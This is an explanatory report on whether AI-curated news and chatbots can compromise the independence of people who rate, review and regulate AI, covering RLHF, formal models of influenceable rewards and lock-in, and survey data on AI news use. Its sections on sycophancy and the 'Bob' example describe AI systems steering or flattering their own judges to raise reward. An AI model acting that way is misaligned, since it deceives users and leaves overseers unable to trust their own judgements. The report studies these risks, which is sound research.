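# Can human overseers stay independent when AI curates their information?

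## What independent human oversight means and how media could weaken it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work of judging AI systems and correcting, restricting or stopping them. Much of it is routine, paid work, such as comparing two answers from a chatbot and picking the better one. Some is professional, as when a senior radiologist reviews scans that a hospital's software has marked as suspicious. Some is political, because legislators and voters decide which systems a country allows. In this broad sense, an overseer is anyone whose judgement helps to train, check, approve or regulate an AI system. Overseers' ratings, choices and decisions form the human signal, which developers and governments treat as evidence of what people want or what is true.

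Overseers also read the news, scroll through social media and ask chatbots questions. A person's information diet is what they take in over a period, and AI curation is the selection, ordering or summarising of that information by a machine-learning system. If a curated diet shifts an overseer's judgement, some of what developers record as human feedback originated with AI. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that this problem arises earlier than the better-known problem of model collapse, in which models lose information because developers train them on the output of other models. Developers can guard against model collapse by filtering out machine-written text or by paying people for fresh material. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that neither remedy helps if AI has already shaped the people who supply the material, but they grant that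 nobody yet knows how often people hand their judgement over to AI.

### Where human judgement enters

The most direct use of human judgement is in training, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A pair of answers in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an idea of what raters choose between. A user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One answer is blunt: practise the slides, get some sleep, stop overthinking it. The other is warmer. It calls the situation stressful, suggests one quick practice run and a couple of main points, and recommends rest. RLHF turns choices of this kind into a changed model in four steps:

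1. Developers take a model that can only continue a text and fine-tune it on sample dialogues until it answers questions.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same message, and raters choose the one they prefer. Developers collect such choices over many messages and many raters.
3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives any answer a single score. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the warm answer, its score comes out about 0.4 above the blunt one's. If 70 do, the gap is about 0.85.
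4. The language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

No person needs to look at the answers in the last step. If raters as a group have come to favor warmer answers, for whatever reason, that preference affects the scores and, through them, what the model writes for everyone.

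RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, where a rater's outlook has little influence. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain real preferences, that human preferences remain central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it still engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

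The second use is review of a system's outputs or actions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report, a system designer watches for declining performance over many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer reads patient reports and orders retraining. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so.

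The European Union's AI Act legally requires this kind of review for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that reviewers be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. The rule covers the output in front of the reviewer and does not mention what that person reads elsewhere.

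The third use is public decisions about AI, such as when the rules of the AI Act take effect. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the Council and the Parliament amended the law on 29 May 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. Those rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Legislators and voters mostly can't compare two texts on a screen, as a rater can. They judge AI by what they have heard about it and by which risks come to mind, so their information diet can influence them more.

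### Independence, contamination and the choice of baseline

An overseer is independent of an AI system when neither that system nor another with the same slant causes the overseer's errors. An overseer can be independent and still do the job poorly. For example, a tired reviewer who misses one fault in five at random is still independent.

Contamination is the difference between the judgement a person gives and the judgement the same person would have given under a stated comparison diet:

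contamination = judgement under the actual diet − judgement under the comparison diet

Suppose a rater who follows an AI-ranked feed scores an answer 62 out of 100 for harm. She would have scored it 55 if she had followed a chronological feed and 60 if she had read a daily newspaper. Her contamination is 7 points relative to the chronological feed and 2 points relative to the newspaper. The figure is meaningful only with a stated baseline. Nobody can observe one person under two media diets at once, so the best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign diets and compare group averages.

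Nobody's judgement was ever free of media influence, so a critic may fairly ask what AI changes. Newspaper editors choose what goes on the front page, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, a review of research on media effects, note that journalists have to present complex issues from some angle to make them digestible. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno recall that the printing press shaped what people thought, and so what was worth printing next. AI has therefore not spoiled some pure human judgement, but we can still compare the effects of AI-curated information with those of other media. That comparison can favour AI, because a good summary may leave an official better informed than a bad newspaper would.

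Whether the errors come from the system under judgement matters more for oversight. An official who reads a newspaper hostile to technology companies will be too harsh on a given chatbot, but the newspaper's slant has no connection with that chatbot's particular faults. If the chatbot summarises his news and tends to omit reports of chatbots giving wrong medical advice, he will underrate a fault he ought to catch. A panel of officials who use the same chatbot will all underrate it.

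### Who runs the curation

The risk is mildest when the curator is unrelated to the system being judged, as when overseers of one company's coding model read another company's news app. The app may distort its readers' views, possibly in the same direction for many of them, but it would hide the coding model's faults only by accident.

The problem is more serious when the AI that curates an overseer's information and the AI being overseen come from the same developer or share training data, because they may then share a slant. The social network X comes close to this. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that X published on 20 January 2026 for recommending posts uses an architecture taken from Grok-1, a language model made by xAI, which also develops the Grok chatbot. An official who follows the news on X and has to form a view of Grok depends on the same developer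 for both. It is unclear how much this matters, because a shared architecture is a weaker tie than shared training data, and the ranking model works from users' past engagement. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether X's recommendations are slanted. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann judged the release less transparent than it might seem. Earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for posts by X's owner, Elon Musk. Now a trained model selects the posts, and any slant in it may not be visible in the code.

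The most serious case is a curator that its developer has optimised for the overseer's approval. Social media feeds are partly like this. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes how ranking systems maximise clicks, likes, shares and viewing time, change what users do, and then train on the changed behaviour. Chatbots can go further, since RLHF rewards approval directly and can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

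*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works out what agreement does to a careful reasoner. Say an overseer tells a chatbot that she thinks a certain medical model is safe, and asks for examples of its answers. Call her hypothesis h and what she already knew d₀. An honest assistant would draw the new examples, d₁, from everything the model has written. A sycophantic one draws them from the cases that fit h. The overseer takes them for independent evidence and updates by the usual rule of probability:

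p(h | d₁, d₀) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Each example that fits h raises her confidence in it, even though the examples would have fitted whether or not h was true and so give her no evidence about it. In the paper's model, people who reason this way become more and more certain but, on average, get no closer to the truth. This happens even though none of them is biased towards confirming what they already think. If the assistant is also the system under review, training it on the overseer's approval can reward it for influencing the overseer as well as for doing good work. Formal models describe this incentive precisely.

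### Changed beliefs and changed salience

An information diet can change an overseer's judgement by changing what he believes, for example when he accepts a false claim about a model's test results. It can also change salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight it gets in a judgement. Accurate information can shift salience too. After a month of accurate stories about chatbots and unhappy teenagers, a rater may mark a breezy reply to a sad teenager as more harmful than he would have before.

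Media researchers distinguish three effects, which Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016) define briefly in *Agenda‐Setting, Priming, and Framing*. In agenda-setting, more coverage of an issue leads people to think it more important. For example, heavy reporting on AI and jobs makes people rank jobs higher among their worries. In priming, people use the salient issue to judge something else, so the same readers now rate a minister's AI policy by what it does for employment and give less thought to security. Framing concerns the way a story presents its subject. Scheufele and Tewksbury give the example of a report that links tax policy to unemployment, which encourages readers to decide about taxes based on what they want to happen to jobs.

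Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. They conjecture that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing needs more attention. If so, a feed that people only skim could still change which risks they have in mind.

Ratings of AI answers seem unstable enough for media to influence them. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. In one dataset, they found a rater who had scored the same neutral chatbot reply 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply answered a question about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers think the rater saw it as balanced one time and evasive the other. The example shows that such judgements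 can change, but they did not vary what raters had seen beforehand, so it is not evidence that media caused the change.

### Effect sizes and shared error

Researchers mainly report shifts in judgement in standard deviations (SD) or percentage points (pp). A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers between people. If harm ratings have an SD of 20 points and a new media diet moves the average by 2 points, the effect is 0.1 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th percentile. Percentage points measure a change in a share, or a move on a scale from 0 to 100. If support for a law goes from 50% to 54%, it has risen by 4 pp.

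A small shift matters more when many overseers share it. Suppose 100 raters each make random errors, typically of 20 points. These errors mostly cancel out, so the average is typically off by only 2 points. With 10,000 raters, it is typically off by 0.2. But if the same feed also lowers every rater's score by 3 points, that shift stays in the average no matter how many raters there are. An error that many overseers make in the same direction is called a shared error. Hiring more raters who use the same feed makes the average look more precise without correcting this error.

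In practice, rating errors do not always cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in one dataset, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. The raters' traits explained little of the inconsistency, and the data cannot show whether media habits contributed to it.

### From a feed to a trained model

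For media to weaken oversight, curation must change what overseers see, which must change what they believe or pay attention to, then their judgements, and finally a trained model or a public decision. Any of these steps can fail. A ranking system may promote stories about one risk, but a rater may not open the app that week. She may see the stories and soon forget them. She may remember them but score answers as before because the rating instructions leave her little freedom. If her scores do change, the developer may discard them as outliers or average them with the scores of people who read other things.

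Evidence about one link therefore cannot replace evidence about the others. An experiment that reorders a feed and measures what users see does not by itself show how they would rate a chatbot, and an experiment in which messages change opinions about a law does not show whether people encounter such messages in ordinary life. The last link also works differently for different overseers. In RLHF, even a slight bias in the ratings alters the reward scores on which the model trains, while a shift of 2 percentage points among voters changes the result only when the vote is close. No known study follows a group of overseers from the information they receive to the behaviour of a trained model.

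## Formal models of feedback from people whom the AI can influence

Formal models can cover the whole chain, from an AI system's output to a change in a person's judgement to the system's later behaviour, because the modeller assumes how each link works instead of measuring it. They show what could happen if those assumptions hold. They do not estimate effect sizes, and values such as a payoff of 100 or a trust level of 0.1 are illustrative rather than measured in people.

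Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out which behavior training rewards when a system can change the person who scores it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out what happens when many people and one language model keep learning from each other.

### Origins in work on recommender systems

Researchers first raised the problem for recommender systems, which pick the next video or post. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Stuart Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will tend to make those preferences easier to satisfy. For instance, a video site that aims for clicks may get more of them from a user who has come to want one predictable kind of video than from one whose tastes are broad and changing.

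The early papers disagreed about the remedy. Some researchers wanted systems that look only one step ahead, so that they would gain nothing later by changing a user. Others gave examples in which even a one-step system does best by influencing people. A 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender suggested instead that looking further ahead could remove some bad influence, such as clickbait. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still an open question whether commercial recommenders learn to influence users in harmful ways over the long term. The evidence on echo chambers was also mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments that found them, studies that did not, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion.

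### A system that can change its own judge

The Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for what each action leads to, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy, or way of choosing actions, has the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout, which amounts to assuming that people never change their minds.

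Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five elements, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of external states, such as what is on a person's screen.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
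- A is the set of actions open to the system. The analysis assumes that doing nothing is one of them.
- T is the transition function. It takes the present external state, the present cognitive state and the action, and gives the chances of each possible next pair of states. The system's influence on the person enters the model here.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. Each scores a step as a person in that state would score it.

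Because θ is so broad, a false belief and a shift in salience both count as changes in cognitive state.

The paper's main example is a man called Bob, who uses a platform that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content puts Bob in an "influenced" state at the next step. Doing nothing puts him in his "natural" state, even if he was influenced before. The appendix gives the payoffs for another example with the same mathematical structure:

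| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants the content, even in a future where he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants it, even in a future where he has recovered. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so someone has to decide which set to use when judging a policy.

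Suppose the developers score each step by Bob's state at that step, roughly as a recommender does when it counts clicks as they happen. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing the content every time loses 100 at the first step, because natural Bob hates it, and earns 100 at every later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing is better over two steps (20 against 0), but showing the content is better over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. The system can arrive at this policy without intending to manipulate him, because the policy earns a higher score.

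Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the AI can get a higher long-run average score with the changed person than with the unchanged one, influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

Scoring every action by what Bob values at the end makes the problem worse. Even over a single step, showing him the content leads him to value it at 100, while doing nothing leaves him valuing doing nothing at only 10. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this scoring method, because a rater compares answers after reading them. An answer can therefore win because it flatters the rater, sounds authoritative or hides information.

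Developers could instead ask Bob once, at the start, and score everything by what he says then, but the best policy would depend on his state when they ask. If he is in his natural state, doing nothing scores 10 a step and showing the content loses 100, so the best policy is to leave him alone. If he is already influenced, showing the content scores 100 a step. Even if he later drifts back to his natural state by chance, the best policy is still to show him the content and influence him again, although he no longer wants it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

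The same thing could happen with a reward model, because developers fit it to ratings from one period and then optimise the chatbot to score well on it. Ratings from a month when one scandal filled the raters' feeds would keep shaping the chatbot after the raters had forgotten the scandal. New ratings would correct this only if the raters had been free to change their minds in the meantime. If the system has kept influencing Bob, his new ratings will favour the same behaviour as before.

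Scoring policies by a person's initial state can also favor those that push the person away from it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. The policy that scores best by his ambition is to urge him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates his life at −10 per step once he is a poet.

### Shortening the horizon

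In Bob's case, a system that plans no more than two steps ahead would not influence him. Shorter horizons help because some kinds of influence take many steps and others reduce reward at first. But even a one-step system will use influence that raises reward immediately. For example, it will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user distrust the site later, while a longer horizon may discourage this. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also warn that a longer horizon could introduce slower forms of influence, such as building up an addiction.

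A longer horizon can either encourage or discourage influence. In a numerical example from the paper's appendix, influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9 points, 8 points and so on downwards, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence is the better policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the worse one for any shorter or longer horizon. A developer who did not know the payoffs could not tell whether shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would remove the influence or introduce it.

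### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluations a system should maximise. ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, is named for Pareto efficiency (no version of the person could gain without another losing) and unambiguous desirability.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
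| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | Show the content, if the horizon exceeds two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Show the content | Gives his earlier views no weight |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Keep him as he started | Locks in the starting view |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Do nothing | Ignores improvements the system could bring, and can still steer people badly |
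| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, with no change to his natural development allowed | Do nothing | Often rules out any useful action |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at the present step only | Keep him as he is now | Permits fast influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of Bob, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Someone must decide which version is right |
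| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, none of whom may end up worse off than under inaction | Do nothing | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

All eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare either lead to influence that people would object to or are so cautious that a tutor or therapy chatbot could hardly do its job. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a clean solution exists, but they note that people manage to help, in acceptable ways, friends whose preferences can change, without a theory of how to do so.

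A second example explains part of their doubt. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores it at +100, even if it comes when she is tired. Bob's payoffs are the same, yet many people would approve of the nudge and few would approve of the conspiracy content. A rule based only on payoffs cannot tell the two cases apart. Similarly, in oversight, an official who has grown stricter about chatbots after a good technical briefing and one who has grown stricter after a month of alarming posts may look identical in the model. Deciding that one of them is better informed requires evidence about the briefing and the posts.

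A critic could object that Bob's case is rigged, because he may be better off influenced if he really gets 100 points of satisfaction a step. Carroll and colleagues answer that this adds up the scores of two different selves as though they used the same scale. Natural Bob could protect himself by reporting a larger penalty for longer horizons, but influenced Bob could then raise his own figures in reply, and so on without end. Their answer doesn't show that turning Bob is wrong, only that a total taken over both Bobs can't determine whether it is.

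Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work and propose that designers should regulate how preferences change over time instead of choosing a fixed target. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and treat values as the most persistent. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiment. The division matters for ratings because a quick choice between two answers may record a short-term want, which a feed could change more easily than a rater's values.

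### How closely oversight resembles Bob's case

A system has an incentive to change a judge only if the judge's later verdicts count towards the system's reward. A ranking system that trains continually on its users' clicks fits this description well. A chatbot trained once on a fixed set of ratings fits it less well, because making next year's raters more lenient would not increase its reward, though it can still gain by swaying a rater within a single answer. If developers keep retraining a chatbot on feedback from its regular users, its influence on them over months of conversation can affect its reward. An unrelated company's news app has no incentive to change how the chatbot's raters judge, even if they read it.

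The model also needs a baseline for measuring influence. Carroll and colleagues use the way a person's evaluations would have developed had the system done nothing, and they count any departure from it as influence. Other baselines are possible, and this one is hard to apply to a feed, which has to show posts in some order. In their clickbait example, they treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They also assume that the designer already knows every cognitive state and what leads to it, but nobody knows this about real raters.

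### People and a model that count the same evidence twice

Bob's errors would mostly disappear in the average of a large panel, but Qiu and colleagues study a process that could give everyone the same error. In their model, N agents (one language model and N − 1 people) try to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of a chatbot's medical answers that are dangerous.

At every step, each agent takes a new measurement of its own. The measurements are noisy but right on average. Each agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements. Its confidence in that estimate is the estimate's precision (one divided by the variance), which grows in proportion to the number of measurements.

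Each agent then combines its private estimate with what others report. Say a person's own evidence points to 10%, with a precision of 4. The chatbot reports 20%, with a precision of 8, and she discounts that precision by half. Both estimates now carry a weight of 4:

combined estimate = (4 × 10% + 4 × 20%) / (4 + 4) = 15%

Her new precision is 8, twice what it was. This is too high because the chatbot's evidence isn't independent of hers. Its report includes what she and everyone else told it earlier, so she is counting some evidence twice. At the next step, the chatbot takes in her inflated confidence and passes it on to all its users.

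A trust matrix records how much weight each agent gives to every other agent's confidence. The row shows who is listening and the column shows to whom:

| | Language model | Person 1 | Person 2 | … | Person N − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … | λ₁ |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Person N − 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |

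Here λ₁ is the weight that training gives to each person's reported belief, and λ₂ is the trust each person places in the language model. A value of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as reliable as one's own. The zeros between people mean they do not talk to each other.

On a round trip, confidence passes from N − 1 people to the language model, which weights it by λ₁, and then back to each person, who weights it by λ₂. The round trip therefore multiplies it by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is greater than 1, confidence feeds on itself and grows exponentially. People's own measurements accumulate only in a straight line, so in time they hardly matter. Everyone becomes more and more certain of a belief that new evidence can no longer move. Qiu and colleagues prove that the chance of the combined beliefs then converging on the true value is zero. If the product is 1 or less, the beliefs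 converge on the truth with certainty. (The theorem as printed refers to the private estimates, but those approach the truth in any case, and the proof concerns the combined beliefs.)

With N = 101 there are 100 people, and the threshold lies at a trust level of 0.1 in both directions:

- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. Recycled confidence shrinks by 19% on every round trip, and after 50 round trips almost nothing is left of it.
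- If both are 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. Recycled confidence grows by 21% on every round trip. If each person puts one unit of confidence into the loop at the start, each gets back about 13,800 units after 50 round trips, although all the people together started with only 100.

A small difference in trust thus determines whether the group ever finds the truth. But "false" in the theorem means anything other than exactly right, so the group's error could be small. The early measurements are correct on average, so with 100 people most of the errors cancel out, and the group could stop at a value close to the truth. The loop does the most damage when the facts change later or when the first impressions are biased in the same direction. The model does not include shared bias. If every measurement were 10 points too low, the group would end up near the wrong answer whether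 trust was above or below the threshold.

### The simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language, with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, playing 100 members of the public and an authority for them to consult. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. One was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority received the group's opinions and gave its own view, and the simulated people then updated their opinions. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

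On the Ginsburg question, opinions started in two camps, with a mean near 0.5. After 200 rounds, they were tightly bunched around 0.9. On all four topics, the group ended near 0.9 or 0.1, and the pattern held over eight runs.

The instructions probably contributed to this. The simulated people were told that the authority had expertise, and that they must take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. The authority was asked to pick a belief already present in the group. No new facts arrived during the simulation, and one language model played every part, so all the participants shared any slant it had. The simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement in text, but not that real people would agree so readily, or that they would move to an extreme if they were allowed to hedge.

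### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They then measured how widely the concepts in users' messages were spread over the tree, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (all unrelated). The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

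If people and chatbots reinforce each other's ideas, diversity should fall over time. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and the rise was statistically significant. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both groups. The researchers suggest that people may have moved different kinds of work to the two models, but say this would not explain the large gap on value-laden concepts. Rising diversity may also mean that people were discovering more uses for a chatbot. An experiment at the Washington Post is further evidence against a general loss of diversity.

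The second test used three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. New versions learn from more recent human data, so if the loop exists, diversity should start falling faster at those dates. The main measure showed this at all three. One alternative measure showed an upward change at one of the dates, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were and when they wrote. In this analysis, version changes had a negative estimated effect on all six diversity measures, but the effect was statistically significant for only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

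Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occur. A new version of a chatbot could change what people use it for without changing what they believe. For example, someone may ask for more marketing copy because the new version writes it well. The test measured the topics of users' messages, not their opinions, and none of the users were known to be rating AI systems. At most, it provides evidence about whether using a chatbot affects what people think and write about. It did not examine whether changes in what people think affect their judgements as overseers.

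### Testing the assumptions behind lock-in

People in the lock-in model treat the chatbot as an independent source. A careful user might correct for its dependence on users, but subtracting her own contribution would barely help, since she is one of a hundred people. She would also need to know how much of an answer repeats earlier answers that other people have adopted and passed back, and chatbots don't normally provide that information.

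If reports came with a record of their origin, software could use it to avoid counting the same evidence twice. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to recognise when several reports come from a single observation. After the same evidence had passed through eight relays, the models' confidence had drifted 89–91% less than it did after ordinary training on the task. This shows that double counting is partly a design choice. But the researchers gave the models this record, and they did not test whether human users discount repeated evidence. Developers face the same problem when they treat evaluators' ratings as independent. One proposed answer is to model what the evaluators believed when they gave their ratings.

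The model also assumes that trust stays fixed as the group grows. Adding people then always pushes the product towards the threshold, so a chatbot with a million users would lock in at tiny levels of trust. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and that a poll of 5 million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. If training averages people's beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1). The group size then cancels out and lock-in requires λ₂ > 1, which means that people must trust the chatbot more than they trust themselves. In the example with 100 people and λ₂ = 0.11, the product falls from 1.21 to 0.11.

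Which version is more realistic depends on how people interpret a chatbot's confidence. Adding up confidence is right when reports are independent, since a poll of 1,000 people is more informative than a poll of 10. But a chatbot seldom tells users how many people's opinions its answer draws on, so they have little reason to trust it more as its audience grows. Personalizing chatbots does not remove the loop either. For a system that learns from only one user, the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1, and that user could meet it if she greatly trusts an assistant that closely follows her views.

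*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a competing model that uses averaging throughout. Each person's new belief is a weighted average of their acquaintances' beliefs and an AI system's report. The weights sum to one regardless of group size, and the model does not account for confidence. The AI system's report is itself an average of its previous report and the population's current beliefs. Everyone ends up agreeing with or without the AI system, so the measure of success is how close the consensus comes to the average of all the information people started with.

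In this model, AI can bring the consensus closer to that average or take it further away, depending largely on how fast the system is retrained. Developers can choose training weights that improve learning across a broad range of social networks if the system updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too fast, because it then keeps taking in beliefs it has just shaped. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that several specialised systems, each trained on people who know about one topic, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. Whether a feedback loop leads a group astray therefore depends on how confidence accumulates and how fast the system learns from its own audience.

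Finally, the lock-in model has no check from outside the loop. People in it keep collecting evidence, but they average it with beliefs in which they have become vastly more confident. More evidence of the same kind would only delay the outcome. A test could prevent it if people accepted the result however sure they were before, such as a trial in which a medical model misses tumours that doctors later confirm. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that do not derive from human opinion as forces against lock-in, but leave open how strong they are. Such checks are available for code, mathematics and many medical questions, but they are much harder to find for the questions on which developers most need human judgement, such as whether a joke is cruel or a reply too blunt.

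### Why clean data may not be enough

Filtering machine-written text out of the training data would not break the loop in the trust matrix, because the loop runs through what people believe. This gives a mechanism for Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno's objection to clean data as a remedy. Their objection also applies to keeping older data, since every such remedy assumes that an AI-free human baseline still exists to be preserved or sampled. Without that baseline, even a dataset with no machine-written text will record behaviour that is no longer independent of AI.

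The argument is strongest for new data. Judgements from before chatbots existed remain independent of them, but they go out of date. Ratings from 2015, for example, don't cover how well an AI agent handled a customer's refund. Dependence in new data is also a matter of degree. If AI curation moves a harm rating by 1 point on a 100-point scale, the rating is no longer fully independent, but it is still very informative about the answer. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't estimate the shift. They cite controlled studies in which generative AI made individual work better or more original while making different people's work more alike. They say nobody has studied what happens when that more uniform work becomes training data for the next model.

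They do not think uniformity is inevitable. Advice can also reach people who could not otherwise afford it and show them options they would have missed. In their account, the outcome depends on whether people merely consult an AI system or adopt its recommendation with little checking. The effect on a population should also depend on how few companies supply the systems, how similar the systems' answers are, how much the systems adapt to each user, and how often people act on the advice. Researchers can measure each of these factors, but the formal models include none of them as measured quantities.

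## Surveys and audits of how much information AI selects or writes

The lock-in model applies to people who regularly consult an AI system, and Bob's case applies to people on a platform that keeps choosing what they see. Surveys give some idea of how many people are in either position. Researchers also audit AI systems by asking them questions and grading the answers, which gives some idea of what those people receive.

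The *Digital News Report 2026* has the broadest survey figures. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, based it on a YouGov poll of 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories, about 2,000 in each. The questions included which sources people had used for news in the past week, which was their main one and how much they trusted the news. The averages below come from two parts of the report, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* and *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (both Reuters Institute, 2026).

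| | Social media and video networks | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Used for news in the past week | 54% | 10% (7% a year earlier) |
| Main source of news | 30% | 1% |
| Respondents who trust the news there | 22% (social media) | 20% |
| Users who always or often click through to the original source | 36% (social media) | 42% |

### Feeds are still the larger channel

About five times as many people get news from social media and video networks as from chatbots, and thirty times as many rely on the networks as their main source. In 2026 these networks overtook television (52%) and news organisations' own websites and apps (51%) for the first time. Among respondents, 43% got news from Facebook and 34% from YouTube.

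Most Facebook, Instagram and TikTok users told the Reuters Institute that they generally see news only while they are online for other reasons. They have not picked a topic, so the ranking system largely decides which issues reach them. Chatbot users have often chosen the issue themselves by asking about it, although 35% of those who use chatbots for news ask for the latest stories. Feeds therefore seem better placed to influence which issues people consider important, and chatbots to influence what people believe about a subject they already had in mind.

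The 54% is only a rough guide to AI curation. Some of these people read mainly the accounts they chose to follow, and much of the news on social media comes from established publishers. The figure also leaves out personalised news feeds such as Google Discover, which many people see on their phones without looking for news. It does not show whether a ranking system favours one political side, which researchers have had to test by experiment, for example on X.

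### Chatbot use is growing unevenly

The rise from 7% to 10% came mainly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Weekly use for news doubled to 14% in South Korea and to 12% in Greece. It did not grow in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany, and the UK had the lowest rate of any country surveyed, at 4%. If developers hire raters where use is growing, those raters may rely on chatbots more than the officials in Washington or London who regulate the same systems do.

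People who use chatbots for news differ from other people in ways that matter for oversight. Among the youngest adults, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. The rate is 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. It is also higher at the political extremes (16% on the far left and 15% on the far right), which the Reuters Institute attributes partly to those groups' greater interest in news.

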